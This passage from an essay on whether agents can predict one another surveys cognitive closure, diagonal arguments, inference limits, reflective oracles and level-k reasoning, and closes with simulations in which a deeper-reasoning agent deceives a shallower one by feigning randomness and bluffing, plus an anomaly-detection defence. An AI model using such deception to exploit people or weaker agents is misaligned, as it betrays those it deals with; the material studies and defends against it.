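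Conitzer considers one case that reverses Nagel's. An AI might be intellectually far above us and still not know what it is like to be human, because it has no experiences of its own. He says the ant analogy is strained here, since the humans in his memoirs do have experiences. But the stronger agent may also lack some understanding that the weaker one has.

The memoirs show what happens to a weaker agent that can't understand its options, but not that humans are in that position. Strong cognitive uncontainability need not be permanent. With enough teaching, someone from the eleventh century could learn how an air conditioner works, though no amount of teaching would get an ant to understand an antifungal.

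### Could humans understand anything?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans may never be able to understand some things. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp it. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the theory of electrons, even though electrons exist. McGinn thought that human minds were closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He argued that introspection shows us only consciousness and looking at the brain shows us only neurons, so neither can give us a concept of what connects them.

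The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls humans "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program too. When people lack a concept, they can invent it, as they did with electrons. On this view, another mind could be faster than ours or hold more at once, but writing and machines can make up for that. Other animals are different because they have no comparable language or mathematics.

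Limited time and working memory make this less reassuring than it sounds. A person working through Deep Blue's search by hand would need years to choose a single move, and might still not see why it was good. People can hold only about four unrelated things in mind at once and can read their notes only a little at a time.

Deutsch's side can answer that people learn to pack many things into one concept. A chess master sees a castled king where a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns. But inventing and learning such concepts also takes time. If understanding a plan takes thirty years and the stronger agent carries it out tomorrow, being able to understand it eventually makes little practical difference.

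It is also unclear who counts as a universal explainer. If the ability is all or nothing, some line must separate the people who have it from those who don't, and nobody has found one. If it comes in degrees, there may be degrees above ours. A chimpanzee comparing itself with an ant might also think that no mind could surpass its own. Deutsch could reply that no chimpanzee can describe a universal computer. That is true, but universal computers are defined mathematically as having unlimited time and memory, which humans don't have.

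Conitzer takes seriously the idea that language and culture let people understand more and more, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important is beyond our understanding. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit, since we still have no good intuitive understanding of it a century after its discovery. This is weak evidence that we couldn't model a stronger agent, because physicists predict the results of quantum experiments extremely accurately without an intuitive understanding, much as the zoologist predicts the bat's behaviour.

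McGinn's example of monkeys shows that some minds are closed to some truths. It doesn't show that ours are, because language and mathematics may make the difference that Deutsch claims. When we are the less capable agent, the analogy with animals therefore supports a warning about options we haven't imagined, and our limited time makes that warning serious even if Deutsch is right. But it gives no reason to think that we would be as helpless as the ants, which couldn't suspect that a drug for the fungus might exist. People can suspect that they are missing something and ask for evidence that a proposal works before they agree to it.

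## Why two agents cannot always predict each other

Ants can't predict people because they can't understand what people are doing. Two people playing rock, paper, scissors understand the game and each other, but they can't both predict the other's move and act on the prediction, however clever they are.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose Anna and Bill play rock-paper-scissors, and each tries to predict the other's move and play the one that beats it. Let rock be 0, paper 1 and scissors 2, counting in a circle so that 0 comes after 2. Each move then beats the one before it. If Anna predicts Bill's move b correctly and acts on her prediction, her move a is one step after his, so a = b + 1. If Bill does the same, b = a + 1. Together these give a = a + 2, which is impossible because two steps around a circle of three never lead back to the start. So at least one player has predicted wrongly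 or failed to act on the prediction.

The proof does not depend on how long the players think or how much they know. If both become a thousand times more capable, the equations still have no solution. If only Anna can predict, the difficulty disappears, because a = b + 1 has a solution for every move Bill might make.

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, makes the same point with a trader who tries to bet on the direction a price will move and a market set up to move it the other way. He adds that if each side is a program that simulates the other before acting, neither program ever finishes, because each is waiting for the other's result. A time limit would make both act, but then at least one could no longer counter the other exactly.

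The same reversal lies behind Nesov's example of a limit on prediction, the halting problem. No program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. The full proof is usually credited to Alan Turing. Suppose someone claims to have such a predictor. We can write a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "loops". When Contrary is given its own text, the prediction is about what Contrary itself will do, and Contrary does the opposite, so the predictor is wrong about at least one program.

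A table shows where the name "diagonal" comes from. Each row gives what one program does with different texts as input.

| Program | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **stops** | loops | stops |
| B | stops | **stops** | loops |
| C | loops | stops | **loops** |
| Contrary | loops | loops | stops |

Contrary does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every row in at least one place. It therefore can't be any of the programs on the list, however many the list contains.

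Both proofs need an agent that learns a prediction and does what the prediction rules out. Many agents have no reason to do this. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road each want to keep to the same side as the other, so their equations are a = b and b = a, which have two solutions, both left and both right. The drivers may still guess wrongly and end up facing each other, but no proof shows that they must. Whether two agents can predict each other exactly therefore depends partly on what they do with their predictions. Someone who wants to be predicted, like a friend you have arranged to meet, is much easier to predict.

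Anna and Bill can also predict each other's choices if they settle for probabilities. If both choose by rolling a die, each can know the exact probability of each choice the other might make, and neither can gain by playing differently.

### A person determined to avoid prediction

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven applied the diagonal argument to people. He calls someone "contrapredictive" if proving a predictor wrong matters more to them than anything else at stake in the choice. Suppose a woman would value a film at 10, a concert at 8 and a walk at 6 if her brother had predicted them, and gets extra value u from doing something he did not predict. She is contrapredictive if u is more than 10 − 6 = 4, because even an unpredicted walk, worth 6 + u, is then better than a predicted film.

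An election forecaster can keep voters from reacting to a forecast by keeping it private, but privacy doesn't protect the brother's prediction. If his sister knows what he knows about her and has time to reason from it, she can reach the same prediction herself and do something else. So his information implies either a false prediction or none.

The brother can't reliably predict his sister by expecting her to do the opposite of what he first predicts. With three options, that tells him only that she won't go to the cinema. With two, it gives him a definite answer, but that answer becomes his new prediction, which she can also work out. Scriven also considers a third person who watches them both. This observer can predict the sister only if she doesn't know what the observer knows, or doesn't care about proving the observer wrong. She can't prove everyone wrong, because with three options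 at most two different predictions can be false.

Scriven accepts that her decision has a cause and that we could explain it afterwards. He denies only that anyone who meets his conditions could have predicted it. If her brother learns something without her knowing, he may predict her decision correctly, until she finds out that he knows it.

He also claims that she can falsify statistical predictions. If her brother predicts that she will stay at home on 30 per cent of evenings, she can stay at home on 70 per cent. But this method fails if he predicts 50 per cent, because subtracting 50 from 100 leaves 50. She could choose another figure, but that would make each evening easier to guess. His prediction and her behaviour can therefore match when probabilities are allowed, which was not possible with exact predictions.

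In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven's argument needs a premise he had assumed without noticing, that both people can finish their calculations. They called this the "Compatibility Premise". The sister can't do the opposite of a prediction until she has worked it out. If her brother can't finish, his failure shows only that he needed more time.

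Suppose one agent has to follow all of another's thinking to predict her, and this takes him an hour longer than the thinking takes her. Suppose also that she needs an hour longer than he does to reproduce his prediction.

| Hours the brother has | Hours the sister has | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | He finishes, she doesn't, and he is right |
| 5 | 10 | She finishes, he doesn't, and he has to guess |
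| 10 | 10 | Neither finishes, and he has to guess |

For both agents to finish, each would need at least an hour more than the other has. Lewis and Richardson say there is no reason to think both can finish, and they take Scriven's strange conclusion as evidence that they can't. They don't claim that the times always depend on each other in this way.

For any sister, there could be a brother with enough time to predict her, and for any brother, there could be a sister with enough time to escape prediction. This makes the premise easy to accept by mistake, but it doesn't follow that some particular brother and sister both have enough time. Similarly, every number has a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

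Scriven might let the sister postpone her choice for as long as she needs. Lewis and Richardson answer that her brother could then do the same. If either of them finished calculating, the other could finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which nobody can do even in principle.

This seems to be a good answer to Scriven, and it gives computing power a role that the rock, paper, scissors equations leave out. Someone who wants to avoid prediction must out-calculate the predictor, and whichever agent calculates much faster will often succeed. But the amount of calculation needed depends on the opponent. In Svozil's example of a market that always rises, a trader who always buys beats the market with almost no computing power.

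### Devices that answer questions about each other

David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, has found limits on inference that apply no matter how much time an agent has. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) describes anything that observes, predicts or remembers as a device that answers yes-or-no questions about the universe it belongs to. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version of the theory.

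Let u stand for one complete history of the universe, past and future. A device is a pair of functions, X and Y. X(u) is how someone has set up the device in that history, including the question they asked it, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be what someone wants to know about that history, such as the weather at noon.

A device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that, in every history where X(u) = x,

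Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

For example, a forecaster weakly infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" The definition is undemanding, since even a device that is right by accident meets it, so failing to meet it is a serious failure.

No device can weakly infer everything. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces at work, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Even with more computing power or better physics, this intellect could not correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answered yes, it would be wrong because its answer was not no, and if it answered no, it would be wrong because its answer was no.

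Suppose we have two devices, Alice and Bob, and how one is set up never restricts how the other can be set up. We ask Bob, "Will Alice answer yes?" and we ask Alice, "Will Bob answer no?" Bob is right only if his answer is the same as hers, and Alice is right only if the two answers differ. They can't both be right, so Alice and Bob can't both weakly infer each other.

Strong inference is more demanding, because it covers everything another device would answer under every setup. Alice strongly infers Bob if, for every setup x_B of Bob and for both questions about his answer ("Is it yes?" and "Is it no?"), Alice has a setup x_A such that

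X_A = x_A implies that X_B = x_B and Y_A = δ(Y_B).

Here δ(Y_B) is Y_B if the question is whether Bob answers yes, and −Y_B if the question is whether he answers no. In words, Alice's setup determines Bob's setup and guarantees that she is right about his answer.

Wolpert proved that no two devices can strongly infer each other, even if setting up one restricts the other. Suppose two devices, Alice and Bob, could. Alice then has a setup x_A that guarantees Y_A = Y_B. Because Bob strongly infers Alice, he has a setup that puts her into x_A and guarantees Y_B = −Y_A. In any history where Bob has that setup, both guarantees hold, so Y_A = −Y_A. This is impossible because Y_A is either 1 or −1.

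The proof requires inference in both directions, so it does not rule out inference in only one. Wolpert shows that every device strongly infers some other device. He also shows that any device whose setups each occur in more than two histories is strongly inferred by some other device. If Alice strongly infers Bob and Bob strongly infers Carol, then Alice strongly infers Carol. Strong inference therefore ranks some devices above others, although Nesov doubted that agents can be usefully ranked by what they can predict.

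We can't learn much about capability from the ranking. Alice has to choose Bob's setup as well as get his answer right, which is more like running a copy of a program on inputs you choose than predicting a stranger. The definition also doesn't limit how much work Alice has to do, whereas a complete model in Habryka's sense has to take little work. With two devices, it may well be that neither can strongly infer the other, even if one is much faster.

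The limit on mutual weak inference applies only if the predictions must always be right. Alice and Bob go wrong only when one of them, say Alice, has to say whether Bob answers yes, and Bob has to say whether Alice answers no. If such pairs of questions are rare enough, each device can be almost perfectly accurate about the other. Wolpert finds a firmer limit when the questions are independent and each device is equally likely to get either one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is always being right, the product of their scores can't exceed ¼. They could each score ½, for example, by always being right on one question and guessing on the other.

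### Simple sequences that defeat a predictor

Contrary has to run the predictor before it can do the opposite of what was predicted. But Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that a sequence written down in advance can defeat a predictor just as thoroughly, so an agent can't avoid this danger by predicting only things that don't react to it.

Legg's predictor p is any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s, guesses the next digit and always gives an answer. For every such predictor, he constructs a sequence by reversing its guesses:

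x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

The predictor gets every digit wrong. For example, if it first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, it will get every digit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 wrong, even though a child could continue that sequence.

Legg measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does the job, and writes it K. A program for the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines to reverse its guesses. So

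K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the predictor. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple as itself. Replacing definite guesses with probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the sequence can always take the digit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then does no better than someone tossing a coin.

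A simple program therefore can't learn to predict every sequence up to a much higher level of complexity. Suppose a predictor eventually learns every sequence of complexity n or less, meaning that it makes only a finite number of mistakes on each. The sequence it fails to learn must then have a complexity greater than n. But that sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p), the predictor's own complexity, must be greater than n − c.

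Under the theorem, no simple predictor can predict every agent of a certain complexity, but a simple predictor may still predict a particular one. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and then consists entirely of 0s, a program that always guesses 0 will predict every digit after the first million. Similarly, an agent with a very complex design may be predictable because it does much the same thing every day.

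Complexity in Legg's sense also differs from strength. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end, if it could run for an impractically long time. A longer program, full of useful rules about openings, might be far weaker. So the theorem bears more on how much knowledge a general predictor must contain than on whether it can predict a stronger player.

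Legg notes that the argument still works if complexity includes computing time, because reversing a digit takes almost no extra time. To defeat a predictor this way, an agent needs about as much computing power as the predictor uses. This agrees with Lewis and Richardson's point about the brother and sister, since an agent with much less computing power can't reproduce the prediction in time to contradict it.

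Legg also describes, for any n, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n, though its own complexity is only slightly greater than n. It runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and follows those that agree with the digits so far. For n = 100, that is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. The predictor must also contain the exact number of those programs that never stop writing digits, which no general method can calculate.

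Svozil turns Legg's sequence into a series of prices. Suppose a trader's program holds one share for a day, bets against one share the next day and then stays out of the market. The price starts at 100 and moves by 10 per cent a day, always against the trader. The trader loses 10 when it falls to 90, then another 9 when it rises to 99. Another trader who knew these prices in advance could have made money every day, but Svozil can construct different prices that would make that trader lose money too.

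### How equals can learn to predict each other

People who play the same game many times can learn from experience. Anna might begin by listing the strategies Bill could be using and giving each one a probability. After every round, she would update these probabilities and choose her best reply to what she then believed. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that her predictions become accurate if she starts by giving Bill's actual strategy a probability above zero, a condition known as a grain of truth.

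The grain-of-truth condition, that each agent's list of possible strategies includes the one the other agent actually uses, is hard to satisfy. Suppose Anna and Bill play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and Anna's list has two strategies for Bill. He either always plays rock or cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order. If he uses one of these, she will know which by the second round. But if Bill also keeps a list and plays the best reply to his beliefs about Anna, his strategy is not on her list. She can add it, but that may change her own best reply, and Bill would then have to add her new strategy to his list. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

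Two negative results suggested that no reasonable set of strategies would work. In 1997 the economist John Nachbar showed that if players' beliefs let them learn to predict every strategy in a varied set, then in many repeated games the best replies to those beliefs lie outside the set. Two players who both choose their best replies would then act in ways that neither has learned to predict.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) found a related problem for players who don't know each other's payoffs exactly. A rational player has a reason to choose at random only if both options are equally good, and small unknown differences in payoffs mean that they almost never are. In a game like matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, an opponent who predicts a definite choice will exploit it. Once the first player notices, they switch, and the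 prediction is no longer right. Foster and Young showed that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use.

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, get around the diagonal argument by answering at random in the cases that would otherwise lead to a contradiction. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number q, and answers whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than q. The program may itself consult the oracle and may toss coins. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly q.

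One version of Contrary asks the oracle whether Contrary will output 1 with a probability of more than ½, and then does the opposite. If the oracle says yes with probability r, Contrary outputs 1 with probability 1 − r, because it outputs 1 only after a no. If 1 − r were more than ½, the oracle would always have to say yes, which would make 1 − r equal to 0. If 1 − r were less than ½, the oracle would always have to say no, which would make 1 − r equal to 1. Only r = ½ is consistent, so the oracle says yes or no with equal probability, Contrary outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle has not said anything false.

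The same thing happens in matching pennies. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads than tails, and plays the best response. If the player who wants a match were more likely to show heads, the other would certainly show tails. The first player would then certainly show tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming tails is more likely leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent outcome is that both show heads half the time, which is also the game's equilibrium. A fixed-point theorem, similar to the one John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that a single oracle can be consistent about all such programs.

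In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a set that contains every computable strategy, along with the best replies to a wide range of beliefs about the set's own members. Two players using strategies from this set can therefore assign some probability to each other's actual strategies from the start, and learn to predict each other.

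A player that accurately predicts what will happen can still play badly, because it may never try a better action. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found that players avoid this problem if they use Thompson sampling, in which each player picks one of its hypotheses at random, favoring the more probable ones, and acts on it for a while. Such players eventually come close to an equilibrium.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, whereas most theories of learning place the agent outside the world it predicts. The agent gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. As before, reflective oracles supply the grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that these agents can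 reason about each other's reasoning ("I think that you think") to unlimited depth.

An agent of this kind is part of its own hypotheses, so it can learn about others from its own actions. Suppose that describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000, since the second copy can reuse the first's description, while a universe with two unrelated agents might need 2,000. Because shorter descriptions get more prior weight, the agent starts out taking seriously the possibility that others are like it.

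An agent's choice can be evidence of what a similar agent will choose, and this can change what it is rational to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. But suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence and thinks there is a probability p that the other player will make the same choice. It then expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and two identical programs can be almost certain to make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat a choice as evidence in this way.

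Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. An agent in this equilibrium can still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently, even if it is right about everything it sees.

All these results assume that the agents have unlimited computing time and consult the same reflective oracle. No program can be such an oracle. A program can at best keep revising its answers so that they approach the oracle's, with no way to compute how close they are at any point. The prior that favours short descriptions, which comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, has a similar problem. His method learns to predict any computable sequence, including all those that defeat Legg's predictors, but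 as Legg points out, it can do so only because it is not itself computable.

The solution also assumes that the players have equally powerful oracles. If one player had a more powerful oracle, it could find out how the other's oracle would answer and do the opposite. Its strategy might then not be on the weaker player's list, in which case the weaker player would no longer have a grain of truth.

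### Identical and slightly unequal computing power

Real agents don't have oracles, and a small difference in their computing power can have unexpected effects. Economists have long argued that rational people who start with the same beliefs should not trade on private information, because the side receiving an offer can infer that the deal is probably bad. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) asks whether limited computing power could make AI agents trade anyway. In its model, each player commits in advance to a pattern of actions that repeats forever, and a player with more computing power has a longer pattern.

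Suppose two players of matching pennies each repeat a pattern of length two, with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss. If both play heads, tails, heads, tails, the player who wants a match wins every round. The other would do better by swapping heads and tails, but then the first player would want to swap as well. Patterns of the same length always line up, so each player could choose a reply to every action of the other. At least one player always averages ½ or less per round and could average 1, so the players never reach an equilibrium.

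Now suppose the player who wants a match repeats a pattern of length two (heads, tails) and the other repeats a pattern of length three (heads, tails, tails). Over six rounds, each action in one pattern meets each action in the other exactly once, and both players score ½. The first player can no longer time choices to fit the other's individual actions and can only exploit the other's playing tails two-thirds of the time. Playing tails throughout would raise the first player's score to ⅔, a gain of ⅙. With longer patterns, the players can get closer to equal numbers of heads and tails, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

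Li and Deng prove that in every game with two players and a limited number of actions, the players can get as close as they like to an equilibrium if the patterns keep getting longer and their lengths are almost the same but never equal. If the lengths are equal, the players can't do this in some games.

The result depends on requiring players to use all their computing power. If they may use shorter patterns, the player with the longer one can cut it to the length of the other's and win every round. Li and Deng show that in matching pennies, one player can then always raise their score by at least ⅓ by changing patterns. If the player with the longer pattern scores less than ⅔, shortening it to the other's length raises that score to 1. Otherwise, the other player scores ⅓ or less and can swap heads and tails to score at least ⅔.

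| Lengths of the patterns in matching pennies | What some player can gain by switching |
|---|---|
| Identical | At least ½ |
| Almost the same but never equal, and growing | Can shrink towards 0 |
| Any length up to each player's maximum | At least ⅓ |

Li and Deng interpret a failure to reach equilibrium as trade because the players keep adjusting their strategies. They use the word loosely, since nobody in the model buys or sells anything. They also find that players with patterns of equal length can line them up and exploit each other exactly, while a difference of one step protects them both. The difference protects them only because they choose their patterns in advance and can't react. A player who could watch the other's coins would recognise a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails within a few rounds, whatever the length of their own pattern.

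## Agents that reason a fixed number of steps about each other

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can reason about each other's reasoning without end because they have unlimited computing time. People usually stop after one or two steps. Economists measure how many steps people take with a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

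### Guessing two thirds of the average

If the other players choose at random, their average will be about 50, so you should guess 33.3. If they have all worked that out, you should guess 22.2, and if they have worked that out too, 14.8. Each further step shrinks the guess by the same factor. Only 0 stays the same when multiplied by two thirds, so 0 is the game's equilibrium.

The level-k model sorts players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at any higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level lower. In the cognitive-hierarchy model, a player assumes that the others are spread over all the lower levels in their true relative proportions. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two models as the ends of a scale, which runs from considering only the level just below to weighing all the lower levels correctly.

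*Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) cites an estimate by the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues that about 20 per cent of people play at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2, with fewer at each higher level. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) also reports that people mostly answer at levels 1 and 2, while experts in game theory guess numbers closer to 0.

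A Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, fits Camerer's figures well if people take 1.5 steps on average. It puts 22 per cent of players at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2. Since there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0, with an average guess of 50, and 60 per cent to be at level 1, guessing 33.3. The level-2 player therefore expects an overall average of 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7.

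| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

If a large crowd plays as in the last column, the average is about 33.5 and the winning number is about 22.3. Someone who reasons all the way to 0 misses by about 22, twice as far as a level-1 player. In this game, knowing how many steps the others reason helps more than being able to reason further than they do.

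Both models avoid the circular reasoning that defeats two players who each try to predict the other exactly, because level 0 is fixed in advance and each higher level depends only on the levels below it. But every player is sure that nobody else thinks as deeply, so when two level-2 players meet, both are wrong about their opponent, and neither player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

A language model's guess is hard to interpret, because many textbooks describe this game, and a model that answers 0 may be repeating what it has read. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, that a model recognises the kind of game and retrieves a level to suit it, rather than computing one from the specific game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that can separate the ability to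 reason one step beyond an opponent from the ability to infer the opponent's level. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, play four games against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one version, the instructions describe the opponent's reasoning, so the model only has to go one step further. In the other, the model sees only the opponent's past moves and has to infer the level.

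### Beliefs about beliefs

The guessing game takes a single round, but over many rounds an agent can also learn about its opponent. The usual way to describe this builds on the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of an agent that can't see everything it needs to know. In the standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens for a growl. It hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90 per cent sure, because at 90 per cent the expected payoff is 10 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −1, the same as for listening. One growl makes the agent only 85 per cent sure, but a second from the same side raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97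 per cent.

Now suppose another contestant can open the doors as well. An agent using an ordinary POMDP has to treat this person as noise, for example as a fixed chance that a door opens each turn. The growls become less informative, because a door may have opened between one growl and the next, and the agent never learns anything about the other contestant. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) adds models of the other agent to the things an agent is uncertain about, and calls the result an interactive POMDP. Some of these models are very simple, such as one in which the other agent chooses every action with equal probability. Others give the other agent its own preferences and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent.

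Nested beliefs could go on forever, so a computable version has to stop somewhere. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the definition. If S is the set of states of the physical world, M the set of models of the other agent, and k the depth of nesting, then the states that an agent considers are

IS₀ = S, and IS_k = S × M_{k−1} for k ≥ 1.

An agent of depth k is uncertain about the world and about which model of depth k − 1 describes its opponent. These models can include simple ones with no nested beliefs.

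Psychologists call k the depth of mentalising. In the experiments below, an agent of depth −1 has no model of anyone and only reacts. An agent of depth 0 models others as having depth −1, an agent of depth 1 models them as having depth 0, and so on.

An agent of depth k doesn't include deeper opponents among the possibilities it considers, so no evidence can make them more probable to it. Extra depth takes more computation, because the agent has to work out what each model of its opponent would do. With ten candidate models at each step, an agent three steps above the bottom has a thousand models to work through there.

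### A confident mistake

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when a deeper agent exploits this gap. In each of the first game's 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything.

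The receiver has depth 0 and believes that the sender is one of three types. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers equally often and ignores the receiver's response. Of the other two types, one wants to keep at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. Both start by offering almost nothing, then offer more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. The receiver should therefore refuse low offers from these two types until the offers improve. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve its later offers, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

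The real sender has depth 1 and can simulate all of this reasoning. It pretends to be random by opening with a fairly high offer, then cuts its offers sharply.

Suppose the receiver starts by giving each type a probability of one third, and thinks that either of the demanding types would open with 0.3 only once in a thousand games. A random sender would do so once in eleven. After an opening offer of 0.3, the probability that the sender is random is

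(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.98.

The sender then offers 0.1 in all eleven remaining rounds. This repetition doesn't count against the hypothesis that the sender is random, though most people would find it suspicious, because a random sender is exactly as likely to make eleven offers of 0.1 as any other particular series of eleven. The demanding types fit the offers poorly, because they would have offered less after each acceptance. Bayesian updating only compares the models on the list with one another, and their probabilities always add up to 1, so the least bad model can end up with a probability close to 1 even when every model is wrong.

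In the simulations, the receiver believed throughout that the sender was random. The sender kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the sender wanted to keep.

Alon and colleagues describe shallower agents as formally incapable of accurately inferring the intentions of deeper ones. Shallower agents can still predict actions, since anyone who simply counted past offers would soon correctly expect another 0.1. But a receiver who predicted every offer this way would still accept them all if it thought that refusing made no difference. To protect itself, it would have to know how the sender responds to a refusal.

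### Bluffing about a hidden game

In the second game, one of two payoff tables is picked at random and used for all 12 rounds. Each round, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column, and the table shows how much the row player wins and the column player loses. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player doesn't. Neither sees the payoffs until the end.

| Table in use and row chosen | Left | Middle | Right |
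|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player of depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. With the first table, the top row is then worth 2 on average and the bottom row only ⅔, so the row player picks the top row. With the second table, it picks the bottom row for the same reason. A column player of depth 0 can therefore infer the table from the row player's choice. When it sees the top row, it picks the middle column, and both players get 0.

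A row player of depth 1 knows what the column player will infer from its moves. When the first table is in use, it starts by choosing the bottom row. The column player concludes that the second table is in use, chooses the left column because it would be safe with that table, and loses 4. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, and the largest possible gap in a single round is 8.

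A column player of depth 2 expects this bluff. It takes the choice of the bottom row as a sign that the first table is in play, chooses the right column and wins 2 a round. The row player has no model of an opponent who recognizes the bluff, so it attributes the surprising choices to random error and keeps losing.

### Noticing that no model fits

Alon and colleagues add a test to the shallower agent, called the ℵ-mechanism after the Hebrew letter aleph. For each type on its list, the agent checks whether the opponent's behaviour looks like what that type would produce. They introduce the test by comparison with a guard ant, which may mistake a parasite for a nestmate because of how it looks, and still notice that the parasite eats and never works.

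In one part of the test, the agent examines the opponent's actions. If a type acts independently in every round, the agent compares how often each action occurred with how often that type should choose it. If a type's actions depend on earlier rounds, the agent simulates many series of actions by that type, compresses each one and the real series with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the results. Twelve offers that are nearly all 0.1 shrink much further than a typical random series, so the agent notices the repetition that Bayesian updating did not detect.

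The other part checks the agent's own total reward. A receiver who accepts every offer from a random sender should collect about 6 units over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. One offer of 0.3 and eleven of 0.1 add up to 1.4, which is more than four standard deviations below the expected total.

If a type fails either part, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, it knows only that it has no model of its opponent. It then stops choosing the best reply to its beliefs and switches to a fixed policy. In the game with offers, this policy is a grim trigger, so the receiver refuses every offer from then on, even though this also lowers its own payoff. In the game with two tables, the policy is minimax. In the first table, the top row's worst result is 0 and the bottom row's is −2, so the row player chooses the top row, as an honest player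 would.

### What the mechanism achieves

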